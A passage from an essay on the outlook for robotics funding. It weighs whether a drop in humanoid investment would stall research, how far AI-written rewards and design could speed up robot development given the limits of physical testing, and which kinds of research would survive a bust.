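The closest precedent may be self-driving cars rather than either AI winter. Uber and Ford scaled back, Argo and Cruise disappeared, and Waymo's cars kept improving because Alphabet kept funding them. Research survived a severe fall in funding, but in very few places. If Alphabet had also stopped funding Waymo in 2020, the outcome might have looked much more like stagnation.

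### Could AI speed up the research?

Some writers expect AI to do the research itself, making the question of a winter irrelevant. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that once AI can do most intellectual work, it will also greatly increase physical production, first by directing human workers and later through robots that build more robots.

AI already does some of this work on a small scale. *Eureka* (Ma et al., 2023) used the language model GPT-4 to write the rewards for reinforcement learning, which normally takes an expert a lot of trial and error. GPT-4 wrote a reward, the software trained a simulated robot with it, and GPT-4 revised the reward based on the results. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Language models have become far more capable since then, and Google DeepMind now uses one to diagnose why its robots fail.

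The usual reply is that robots still have to be tested in the physical world. Suppose that AI makes a fraction p of the work on a new robot k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. If design and programming take half the time and AI does them ten times faster, the project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast design would only double the speed.

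The formula assumes that physical work takes as long as before, but much of it could take less time. A hundred robots can finish 3,000 test picks in a hundredth of the time one robot needs, and a better simulator could make many trials unnecessary. Testing for wear is harder to speed up. If a cable works loose only after 2,000 hours of walking, a hundred robots will reveal the fault more reliably but not much sooner, unless engineers find a way to speed up the ageing. Understanding AI makes the same point about legged robots, whose safety problems "don't necessarily benefit from quicker AI progress."

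AI-run research would probably help most with control policies, simulation and analyzing failures, and least with durability, safety certification and factories. That would be enough to change the outlook for manipulation if Gervet or LeCun is right about the main obstacle, but it would help less if the Financial Times column is right.

### A fall in funding without a halt in research

Investment in humanoid robot companies looks more likely than not to fall sharply within the next few years. Their valuations depend on general-purpose robots arriving soon, and most people who build robots expect that to take longer. A winter across robotics, with several years of falling investment and laboratory closures, looks much less likely because too many funders have other reasons to continue. A slump in AI as a whole could change that, since it would hit many of these funders at once.

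Some research would continue almost unaffected after a humanoid bust, because cheap arms, public datasets and downloadable models let a university group do serious work on a modest budget. Large-scale data collection depends more on company funding, since no university could pay for recordings of human handwork on Generalist's scale. If robots mainly lack such recordings, a loss of funding could slow progress even while most laboratories stay open. If LeCun or Brooks is right that the companies are recording the wrong thing, losing that data collection would do much less harm.
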